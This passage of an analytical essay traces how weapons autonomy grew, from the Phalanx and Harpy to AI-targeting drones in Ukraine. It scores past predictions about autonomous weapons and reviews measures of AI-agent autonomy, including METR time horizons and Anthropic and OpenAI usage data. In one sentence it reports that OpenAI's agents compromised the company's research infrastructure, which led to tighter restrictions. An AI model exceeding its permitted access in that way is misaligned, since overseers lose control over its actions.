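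Bode worries that a person in this position will have no real say, partly because of automation bias and partly because the software strips out context that an analyst might have used to question its advice. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "nonsensical" because operators are under constant pressure to agree with the machine. His point about incentives is a good one, because approving a correct target counts as success, but an officer who rejects a wrong one may never be able to prove it was wrong, since nothing happens afterwards.

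This does not make every approval meaningless, and armed forces could reduce the pressure by giving officers more time or by checking a sample of rejected targets. Human analysts working in a hurry could also produce a bad list. But analysts can produce only so many targets a day, and software largely removes that limit. Each name then gets less attention unless the army adds reviewers as fast as the list grows.

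### Crews, costs and a new American command

Drones fly about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, or nearly 24 drones for every missile.

These figures show why both armies want more autonomy, but they don't measure it, since a war in which people steer every drone by hand could produce the same ones. It takes three to six people for one small attack drone to hit a target. There is a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

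The wish to save on crews explains little of why machines took over targeting before 2015, but it explains more now. In a small drone team, the pilot and the sensor operator mainly find and hit targets, so an army that wants to do without them has to automate those tasks. Jamming is another reason to automate them, as it was for the Harpy.

For a richer military, uncrewed weapons save lives and reduce the need for rescue missions. Bondar and Mande give an example from the American war with Iran. An F-15E fighter went down over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, and rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. They conclude that commanders should replace people at the front with machines, moving the people first to remote controls and eventually from in the loop to on the loop.

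American spending plans for autonomous warfare have grown abruptly. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with 225 million dollars and requested roughly 54 billion for it for 2027, about 240 times as much. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

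*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable for the new command. Planners were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and put forward a commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this rank needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

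The command's name implies more autonomy than its mission does. The memo describes the job as building cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, and an unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground who makes every decision. So far the command has brought a jump in money and organisation. It could easily lead to a jump in autonomy, since the same headquarters would decide what to buy and have to deal with the shortage of pilots.

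### More of the same, or a break

Much of this fits the older history. Terminal guidance lets a drone steer itself over the last stretch to its target, as homing torpedoes did. Operators leave the same decisions to the Molniya as to the Harpy, and Delta gained its functions one at a time. Automation has again gone furthest against targets in the air. According to UNITED24 Media, AI-assisted interceptor drones account for nearly 30 per cent of the aircraft and drones that Ukraine brings down, with success rates as high as 95 per cent.

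Buyers are still cautious too, at least when they talk to manufacturers. Fortem, an American company, makes DroneHunter, a drone that chases other drones and catches them in a net. It flies the whole pursuit by itself, and Ukraine has used it in the war. But Adam Robertson, a co-founder, told Undark that "without exception" customers want a human to authorise the hunt. The maker of South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun had found the same preference more than a decade earlier.

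The argument for a break from gradual growth is that machine learning, low prices and huge numbers have arrived together. To make an older weapon attack a new kind of target, engineers often had to find a signal the target gave off, such as a radar beam or propeller noise. With machine learning, they can train a program on pictures of almost anything. The computer to run it costs a few hundred dollars, and Ruberry notes that Russia can get one through resale markets even though Nvidia does not sell there. Civilian products are also easy to adapt into weapons. Fortem's founders originally planned to deliver packages, and Robertson said that switching the software from avoiding other aircraft to attacking them was almost as simple as changing a plus sign to a minus.

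Learned recognition also makes a weapon harder to check. A sailor could read the three tests that the Phalanx applied to an incoming object and work out which friendly aircraft would be in danger. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read which kinds of target the Molniya had been trained to recognize, but they couldn't tell from that list what else the program might mistake for a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone flies on without a link, it may be impossible to establish what it detected, even after the strike.

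McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. The incentives are real, but they have not done so yet. On the evidence up to late 2026, capability appears to be growing incrementally, as before, but faster. One important change is that the targets now extend beyond radars and ships to ordinary objects on land. What militaries permit has changed unevenly, since Ukraine's rules still forbid what Russia appears to be doing.

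The case for a break from gradual growth is strongest for how widely autonomous weapons are used. Loitering munitions like the Harpy were rare and specialised, but Ukraine and Russia already have the drones, launch crews and supply lines, so they could spread autonomous targeting by adding a cheap computer and some software. If an army that launches 200,000 drones a month let one in a hundred choose its own target, drones would make 2,000 such choices a month. The other 99 per cent would look the same as before, and outsiders might learn of the change only by examining drones that failed to explode.

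## How past predictions about autonomous weapons turned out

People have been predicting when autonomous weapons would arrive since at least 1983, and several of the predicted dates have passed. If those dates were usually too early or too late, anyone forecasting AI agents would want to know. But most of the well-known predictions can't be scored, because they lack at least one of a defined event, a deadline and some agreement about what evidence would settle them.

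### DARPA's plan of 1983

In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned about a decade of work on machine intelligence. It thought the results might let the military send "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on distant reconnaissance and attack missions.

DARPA also had a much more specific goal, a robot vehicle that could drive up to 50 kilometres across country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. The vehicle's vision system had a milestone every two years, from recognising crude objects in simple terrain in fiscal year 1986 to reconnaissance in changing surroundings in 1992. This was ambitious, because one university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor and would have taken about 17 months to travel the 50 kilometres that DARPA wanted to cover in roughly an hour.

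DARPA spent over a billion dollars on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks, but did not get the driverless vehicle it had planned. No vehicle finished the agency's desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004. Five completed a 212-kilometre course the next year, and the fastest averaged about half the top speed in the 1983 plan. The prediction was therefore more than a decade too early, which is fairly clear because distance and speed are easy to measure.

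The prediction about attack vehicles is harder to score. DARPA wrote that some "smart" munitions and cruise missiles were already autonomous, so the score depends largely on what it meant by "completely" autonomous. By the early 1990s Israel had the Harpy, which could fly hundreds of kilometres and choose which radar to attack. If the Harpy counts as completely autonomous, DARPA was right about air vehicles and roughly right about the date, but wrong about the method. DARPA expected machines that could see and reason, whereas the Harpy mainly needed a radar receiver and enough fuel to keep searching.

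### Military roadmaps

American planners of the 2000s were vaguer. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes several of them. In 2004 the Navy imagined underwater vehicles that would find, identify and destroy an enemy "all autonomously". It called this idea "admittedly futuristic", although the CAPTOR mine had been able to do something close to this since 1979. A roadmap for ground robots described full autonomy as the "ultimate goal".

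The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) dates its last stage, the "Path Toward Full Autonomy", to fiscal years 2025 to 2047. That stage includes automatic target engagement and swarming. The forecast can't be judged wrong until 2047, and even then the Air Force could defend it, because the plan made the technology conditional on legal and policy decisions. IEEE-USA InSight quotes a passage from the plan that leaves political and military leaders to decide whether machines should make lethal decisions.

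The same planners also set a precise goal. By the end of fiscal 2010, they aimed to upgrade the control stations for Predator and Reaper drones so that one pilot, with four sensor operators, could control up to four aircraft on undemanding flights. An outsider with access to a control station could have checked whether they met this goal. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the whole plan less than five years after it appeared, before anyone could check the long-range part.

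In 2011, according to Human Rights Watch, Britain's defence ministry estimated that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025, and that artificial intelligence, as opposed to "complex and clever automated systems", was 5 to 15 years away. Both dates have now arrived. But the ministry reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's intent, and by "true" artificial intelligence it meant a capacity to think like a human. Two people who agree on what today's drones and computers can do could still disagree about whether these predictions came true.

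### The warnings of 2012 and 2015

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch reported that "some" military and robotics experts thought fully autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". The next day Steve Goose, its arms director, wrote for Human Rights Watch (2012) that "many" experts thought "sophisticated" versions might be fielded in that time, and that some of them expected cruder versions in "years not decades". Goose thus attributed the forecast to more experts and applied it to fielding, which normally comes later than development. Because he also included cruder versions, almost any date could fit the forecast.

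Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that could select and engage targets without human intervention, and wrote that they did not yet exist. It classed the Phalanx as merely automatic, reasoning that such a machine follows a set sequence in a structured environment. That distinction is defensible, but it is harder to defend listing the Harpy among weapons whose use of lethal force people still controlled, because the organization itself described the Harpy as looking for hostile radar signals and then destroying the target. The classification suited a campaign for a pre-emptive ban, which makes sense only for weapons that do not exist yet.

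The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, announced on 28 July 2015 and signed by more than 34,000 people, predicted that deploying autonomous weapons would be "feasible within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. The signatories gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles, and drones whose targets people choose.

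A week later, Bishop and Parikka (2015) objected in *The autonomous killing systems of the future are already here* that the capacity to build such weapons had existed since at least 2002, when drones became able to select targets and fire on them by themselves. They seem to have been wrong about the drones. In 2012, Goose still described armed drones as having a person who selected the target and decided when to fire. But the objection was reasonable, and the Harpy would have been a better example.

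| Prediction | Event | Date given | By late 2026 | Clear enough to score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 1983 | Robot vehicle drives 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | About 1992 | Missed by more than a decade | Yes |
| DARPA, 1983 | Completely autonomous attack vehicles | The coming decade | The Harpy came closest in that time | Only if "completely" has an agreed meaning |
| U.S. Air Force, 2009 | Automatic target engagement and swarming | Fiscal 2025–2047 | Plan replaced in 2014; period has just begun | No |
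| British defence ministry, 2011 | Fully autonomous swarms available | 2025 | Reports of small groups of drones finding their own targets | No |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Fully autonomous weapons developed | By 2032 to 2042 | A Russian drone apparently picked its own target in July 2026 | No |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Deployment of autonomous weapons feasible | "Years, not decades" | Probably true | Partly: a clear example but no deadline |

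We cannot conclude from these six predictions that experts on autonomous weapons are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. The only one with a clear outcome was a prediction about driving that proved wrong.

### One prediction, four verdicts

Whether the open letter's prediction came true depends heavily on which event counts as fulfilling it. One way to score it is to read "years, not decades" as within ten years, and to check whether anybody had by July 2025 used the kind of weapon it described. This test is stricter than the original claim, which concerned only what was feasible.

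| What counts as the event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A gun like the Phalanx, which fires by itself under supervision | Already true when made, since 1980 |
| A weapon like the Harpy, which searches for a radar and attacks it | Already true when made, since about 1990 |
| A drone that picks out people by itself, on the strength of any published report | True, because of Libya in 2020 or Bakhmut in about 2024 |
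| The same drone, but with physical evidence of how it chose | False |

The last two rows are the fairest tests, because the signatories' example was a drone that hunts people. Both rows describe the same event, and their verdicts differ only because the standard of proof differs. The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia left the best physical evidence so far, but it came a year after this deadline and was searching for propane tanks, not people.

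The word "full" also makes the prediction hard to judge, because a sceptic can always point to anything a person still did and conclude that the autonomy was not full. Someone chose the Harpy's search area, for example, and someone sent the Russian drone to a particular petrol station. On the strictest reading, the prediction would remain unresolved until a weapon launched itself.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

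People on forecasting platforms estimate the probability of an event, and an administrator later records whether it happened. The questions usually come with written rules, so they ought to avoid these problems, and a few did.

The 124 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* collectively put the chance at 38 per cent. The question resolved "no" in January 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* Founders Pledge had cited the forecast in an earlier report and thought it had been close. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The crowd's score was 0.38², or about 0.14, where zero is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. That is better than a coin toss, but one question is weak evidence of the crowd's skill,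 because an event with a 38 per cent chance fails to happen most of the time anyway.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) was the most carefully worded question. It used the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, required that the drone had attacked a person autonomously, and relied on a statement by someone authorised to make one. In one scoring period, at the end of 2021, the crowd put the chance at 0 per cent, but an administrator later voided the question. Even if it had run its course, it would have measured only acknowledgement, because the military could have used such a drone without saying so.

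Other forecasting questions are still unclear about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In May 2025 Metaculus asked when a G-20 member would first field fully autonomous lethal AI weapons, with nobody in the loop. The median answer from 17 forecasters was May 2031, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and July 2037. But G-20 members Turkey, South Korea, India and China had all bought the Harpy long before the question opened. The forecasters presumably thought the word "AI" ruled it out, and perhaps it does. If so, the forecast is as much about the kind of software in the weapon as about who chooses the target.

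Traders commenting on Manifold's *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?*, a small betting market, wondered whether cluster bombs, cruise missiles or a Reaper drone on autopilot were autonomous weapons. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* has rules meant to settle such arguments beforehand. A strike under human supervision counts if the AI attacked before the supervisor could or did intervene. The AI must also be a particular type of model, which outsiders could probably confirm only from captured hardware or a leak.

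Forecasting questions about public statements are the easiest to resolve. The Metaculus question *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?* resolved "no" after 15 forecasters had put the chance at 17 per cent. Anyone could check the answer, but readers learn almost nothing about weapons from it.

### Warnings that were right about the direction

It may be unfair to judge these warnings only by their accuracy, because Human Rights Watch and the signatories of the open letter wanted to prevent something. They were right that machines would choose more targets, which was less obvious then than it may look now, because hardly any targeting tasks had passed to machines since about 1990. The signatories also expected autonomous weapons to spread to every significant military power and to be cheap, since they need no rare materials. The computer in the Russian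 drone does cost only a few hundred dollars. A government that had acted on the letter in 2015 would have been better prepared than one that waited for a forecast with a precise date.

A warning can also look wrong in hindsight because people heeded it. The 2012 report's effect on diplomacy is clear enough. Campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and by November of that year 117 states had agreed to hold talks, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. Some armed forces may also have held back as a result, but there is little evidence that they did. The Pentagon had cancelled the LOCAAS munition in 2007, well before the campaign, and it issued its directive on autonomous weapons two days after the 2012 report, too soon for the report to have prompted it.

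Such warnings are still poor evidence about timing. To learn from them, a forecaster would need a conditional version written at the time, such as "without a treaty, at least one army will use a weapon of this kind by 2025".

### Writing a forecast about AI agents

A well-defined forecast can still be badly wrong. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, recalls that most AI experts had expected computers to need another 15 to 20 years to beat even a high-ranking player at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best in March 2016. Because everybody agreed on what winning meant, the experts found out that they were wrong and could adjust their other forecasts. People who predict "fully autonomous" weapons can seldom do this, because there is no such agreement on what the term means.

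"AI agents will be fully autonomous by 2030" would have the same fault. Some people would say it was already true because agents write and run programs without a person choosing each step, while others could still deny it in 2030 because a person sets the goal. A better forecast specifies the kind of growth, how to measure it and how to decide the answer if the information is never published. One such forecast would be "In December 2030, at least three of five named companies will let their coding agents release software to customers without a person approving each release. The answer will be based on published company policies or an outside audit, and a company that discloses neither counts as a no." This covers only what agents are permitted to do, and it could be wrongly judged false if a company kept its practices secret, but forecasters would know in advance how the forecast would be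 judged.

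## How the autonomy of AI agents has been measured

Forecasters of AI agency have better data than forecasters of weapons autonomy had, because testers and AI companies now publish figures on agents every few months. The best-known figure measures capability. Others measure how long agents run unattended, how often users let them act without asking permission, and how much work companies give them.

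### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only five minutes for a task that takes a programmer an hour.

METR arrives at the figure in four steps.

1. It collects tasks, mostly from software and AI research, that take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. The set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228.
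2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the successful times. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.
3. The model tries each task several times, usually eight, and passes or fails each time.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model's success rate is 50 per cent.

METR (2026) gives the curve in a technical note. It is equivalent to:

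**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is 0.6, the model completes half of eight-hour tasks, so a manager who gave it a day's work would still have to check whether it had succeeded. It completes 78 per cent of one-hour tasks and reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

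### From an hour to a working day

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was about every seven months since 2019.

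At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, going from a one-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes three doublings, or 10.8 months. The curve is smooth, but companies release models on particular days. If a model has a seven-hour horizon and its successor comes out two months later, exactly on trend, the successor's horizon is 7 × 2^(2 ÷ 3.6), or about 10.3 hours. The statement "AI can do a full working day's task" then becomes true on the day of the release, even though progress has not sped up.

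The date also depends on how reliable the model has to be. After models reach an eight-hour horizon, the horizon would have to double another 3.3 times, which would take about a year, before they could do eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a jump is of little use for a trend this steep, because ten years of doubling every 3.6 months would turn a one-hour horizon into one of more than a million years. Much smaller jumps would matter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, at two hours and 18 minutes. At that year's rate of growth, an eight-hour model would have arrived about eight months early, which is a long time for anyone preparing for it.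 Progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years, but the jump did not happen, despite much larger training runs.

### How uncertain the horizon is

METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The other lengths were estimates, and METR found that one estimate in five was off by more than a factor of four. The choice of tasks matters even more. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours and 11 minutes on those that METR had kept private. Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's horizon, because they make the fitted curve steeper. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen to nine hours.

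These problems affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current rate, that is only a little over four months of progress, so it matters much more to someone deciding which tasks to give an agent today than to someone forecasting the next five years. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

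A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. A computer can check most of the answers, and developers can train models heavily on such problems. METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody can yet estimate its doubling time as confidently as for tasks a computer can check.

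Horizons are shorter on companies' internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons predicted from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI's and Google's models achieved on the companies' own tasks. At 80 per cent success, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents had an 80 per cent horizon of roughly 12 minutes on real research tasks around the start of September. The predictions were extrapolated from a general index of capability, not measured directly by METR, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, gaps this large are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can be left alone for 27 hours.

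### Abilities that appear abruptly

Before METR published its first curve, researchers were arguing about whether language models improve in jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as some kinds of arithmetic, at which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

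If a model must get all ten steps of a task right to pass, and each step has the same independent probability of success, the model's chance of passing is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an agent's accuracy on single steps improves steadily from 50 to 99 per cent, its success rate on whole tasks barely changes for a long time and then rises rapidly. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that this rise does not require a sudden change inside the model. But a company that wants an agent to run its payroll needs the whole task done, since getting nine steps out of ten right may still leave the staff unpaid. For that company, whole-task success is the better measure, and its rapid rise is a real improvement.

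METR's results include sudden jumps on individual tasks. Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one public task, training a small chat model, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded every time. On another, finding a formula that fits some data, the success rate rose from zero to 83 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. The jumps mostly disappear when these tasks are averaged with more than 200 others, but a person whose job consisted of one of them would still have seen a sudden change.

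Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no unit of AI capability represents the same amount of improvement at every level, as one degree Celsius represents the same increase anywhere on the thermometer, so nobody can say how big an improvement was in general. This equally weakens claims that overall capability is growing smoothly and claims that it has leapt. It does not affect narrower claims, such as "agents now finish most two-hour bug fixes".

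Progress can also accelerate without a jump at any single release. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on another test, in which models had no external tools, though it had little earlier data for comparison. Faster progress would make the eight-hour agent arrive sooner.

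### What users let agents do

Capability tests leave out the user, who may approve every step or none. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions to show how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and other agents that customers built on its models.

The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

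Turn length increased smoothly even when Anthropic released new models. The company infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible, but turn length is weak evidence for it. People move to new models at different times, which would smooth out a jump, and a better model may finish the same work sooner.

Permission is easier to see in the settings. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had reached 750 used it in more than 40 per cent. Each user can make the switch in a second, but the average share of sessions with automatic approval rises gradually. Part of the difference may be that people who dislike delegating may stop using Claude Code long before their 750th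 session.

The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. In the terms used for weapons, they had moved from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active supervision. They show that users were not simply ignoring the agent, but not how many mistakes users missed. However, a programmer can usually test the code and undo a bad change, while a Patriot crew could not undo a launch.

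For agents that customers had built themselves, the researchers could see only single actions, such as running a program or sending a message. They used Claude to classify nearly a million of them:

- A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent.
- On the simplest tasks the share was 87 per cent, but on highly complex ones it was 67 per cent.
- Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.
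- Nearly half were in software engineering.

Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the first two figures are probably too high. But a customer's staff may have reviewed work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people.

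These findings describe one company's customers up to early 2026. The company sells the agents and uses the findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The argument has some merit, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them, but it also serves the company's commercial interests.

Use has since grown quickly. A later report from Anthropic, based on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, estimated that the average Claude Code user used it for 20 hours a week. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

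### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the clearest example of the use of agents growing faster than their independence. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. A few users accounted for much of this. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

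People still steered the harder work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's next set of figures that by November agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They monitored training runs well but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

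That summer, OpenAI abruptly tightened its agents' permissions instead of loosening them. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it restricted Astra, its most capable model, to more secure systems because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. The new rules changed which models OpenAI trained much more than how much training it did. In the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers made up about 85 per cent of the loss by giving more to other models.

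### How forecasters found out

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an investigation with unusual access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

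METR's report surprised professional AI forecasters. A week later, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already "much better at AI research than I had realized". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts of when a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given a 50 per cent chance that it would happen before 2029. After METR's report, every member of the group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

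Anthropic's staff had been using these agents every day for months, so the sudden change was mainly in what outsiders knew. The forecasters also had to accept much of this information without checking it, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

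## Whether the weapons record fits AI agents

The history of autonomy in weapons covers more than eighty years, while measurements of AI agents cover only a few. The longer record is the main reason to use weapons as a guide, but it could easily mislead forecasters if weapons are too unlike AI agents.

### One case, many classes

AI agents could be classed as weapons, but they are also software, labour-saving machines and, some would say, a new kind of worker. Each class has its own history and supports its own forecast, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

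Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers his age die at a much higher rate than marathon runners, and the insurer might find only a handful of people who do both. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, and not only the theory that a probability is just a frequency, as many philosophers think. Part of Hájek's solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The man has one chance of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and the two do not conflict. But the insurer still has to decide which one to base the premium on, and Hájek conceded that this practical problem remains.

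Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the reference class problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can find out which classes predict deaths well. But a forecaster of AI agency has only one case, and won't learn whether the chosen class was a good one until the forecast is no longer needed.

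Forecasters have argued for years about which past events to compare AI with. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described how three people, himself included, put the arrival of self-improving AI into three different classes. One put it among past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson put it among the great accelerations in growth, such as farming and industry, and predicted that the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, after which earlier trends were a poor guide.

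Yudkowsky called arguing over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes the game as ending with each player saying, "I’m taking my reference class and going home." Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that people should compare how well each way of classifying events had worked before. This is sensible, but as *Multitudinous outside views* points out, a forecaster needs some idea of which events are similar before choosing a class.

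Reference classes work well for forecasting tasks like homework. In one experiment, students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. Yudkowsky accepts a forecast from past essays because the next essay resembles them about as closely as they resemble one another.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that forecasters were using the good reputation of such cases to support much weaker reasoning. "Outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but they also applied it to trends, expert opinion and even the feeling that something sounded too weird to be true. Kokotajlo guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and asked people to name the method they were using. One reviewer thought that banning the phrase went too far, because it is still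 useful to distinguish broadly between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. But Kokotajlo's more specific terms help here, because they treat an analogy as something like a reference class with lower standards, which may rest on fewer cases and looser similarities.

By that standard, the weapons record is an analogy. Contractors built the Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy for armed forces, each to attack a few kinds of target. An agent that repairs software differs from all of them more than they differ from one another. How much a forecaster can learn from these weapons depends on which features they share with AI agents.

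### Where weapons and agents are alike

The weapons record probably fits AI agents best on competition. Navies automated their guns because their enemies' missiles became faster, and companies adopt agents partly because their rivals do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with agents working alone. Delegation would then spread among people who still nominally do the job, as it did among radar operators. But competition did not force every army to keep up. Germany, Britain and the United States abandoned munitions like the Harpy and left most of the market to Israel. A software company would find it much harder to go without agents if its rivals worked twice as fast with them.

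The pressure for speed is weaker for AI agents than for weapons. If a programmer takes an hour to approve a change, the work is delayed by an hour, but a Phalanx crew that took that long to respond would lose the ship. Companies that remove the programmer mostly want to save money, so they can keep a person to approve changes if they are willing to pay for one. Agents that defend computer networks may be an exception, since the attackers may also be machines.

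People have handed work to AI agents one function at a time, as the American air defence network SAGE took over one step after another. OpenAI's researchers let agents monitor training runs while doing nearly all the high-level planning themselves.

Approval also tends to become routine. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI system that can only give advice, and concludes that it "becomes an actor at the rate its user stops second-guessing it". That rate depends on the system's own answers, which is a problem for safety tests. A tester may find before launch that no single answer could do much harm, because the user would check it. After a thousand good answers, the same user may follow the next one without checking. Users of AI agents may therefore come to trust them without the kind of training that taught U.S. Army Patriot crews to trust their system.

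People stretch definitions in both fields. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would at some point make AI research go twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether a simple program that helped lay out a computer chip would count if the chip then let people write papers in half the time. Christiano answered that the entire field would have to move twice as fast. Without a definition that firm, people can always decide that today's agents fall short of autonomy, as they did with the Harpy.

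### Where they differ

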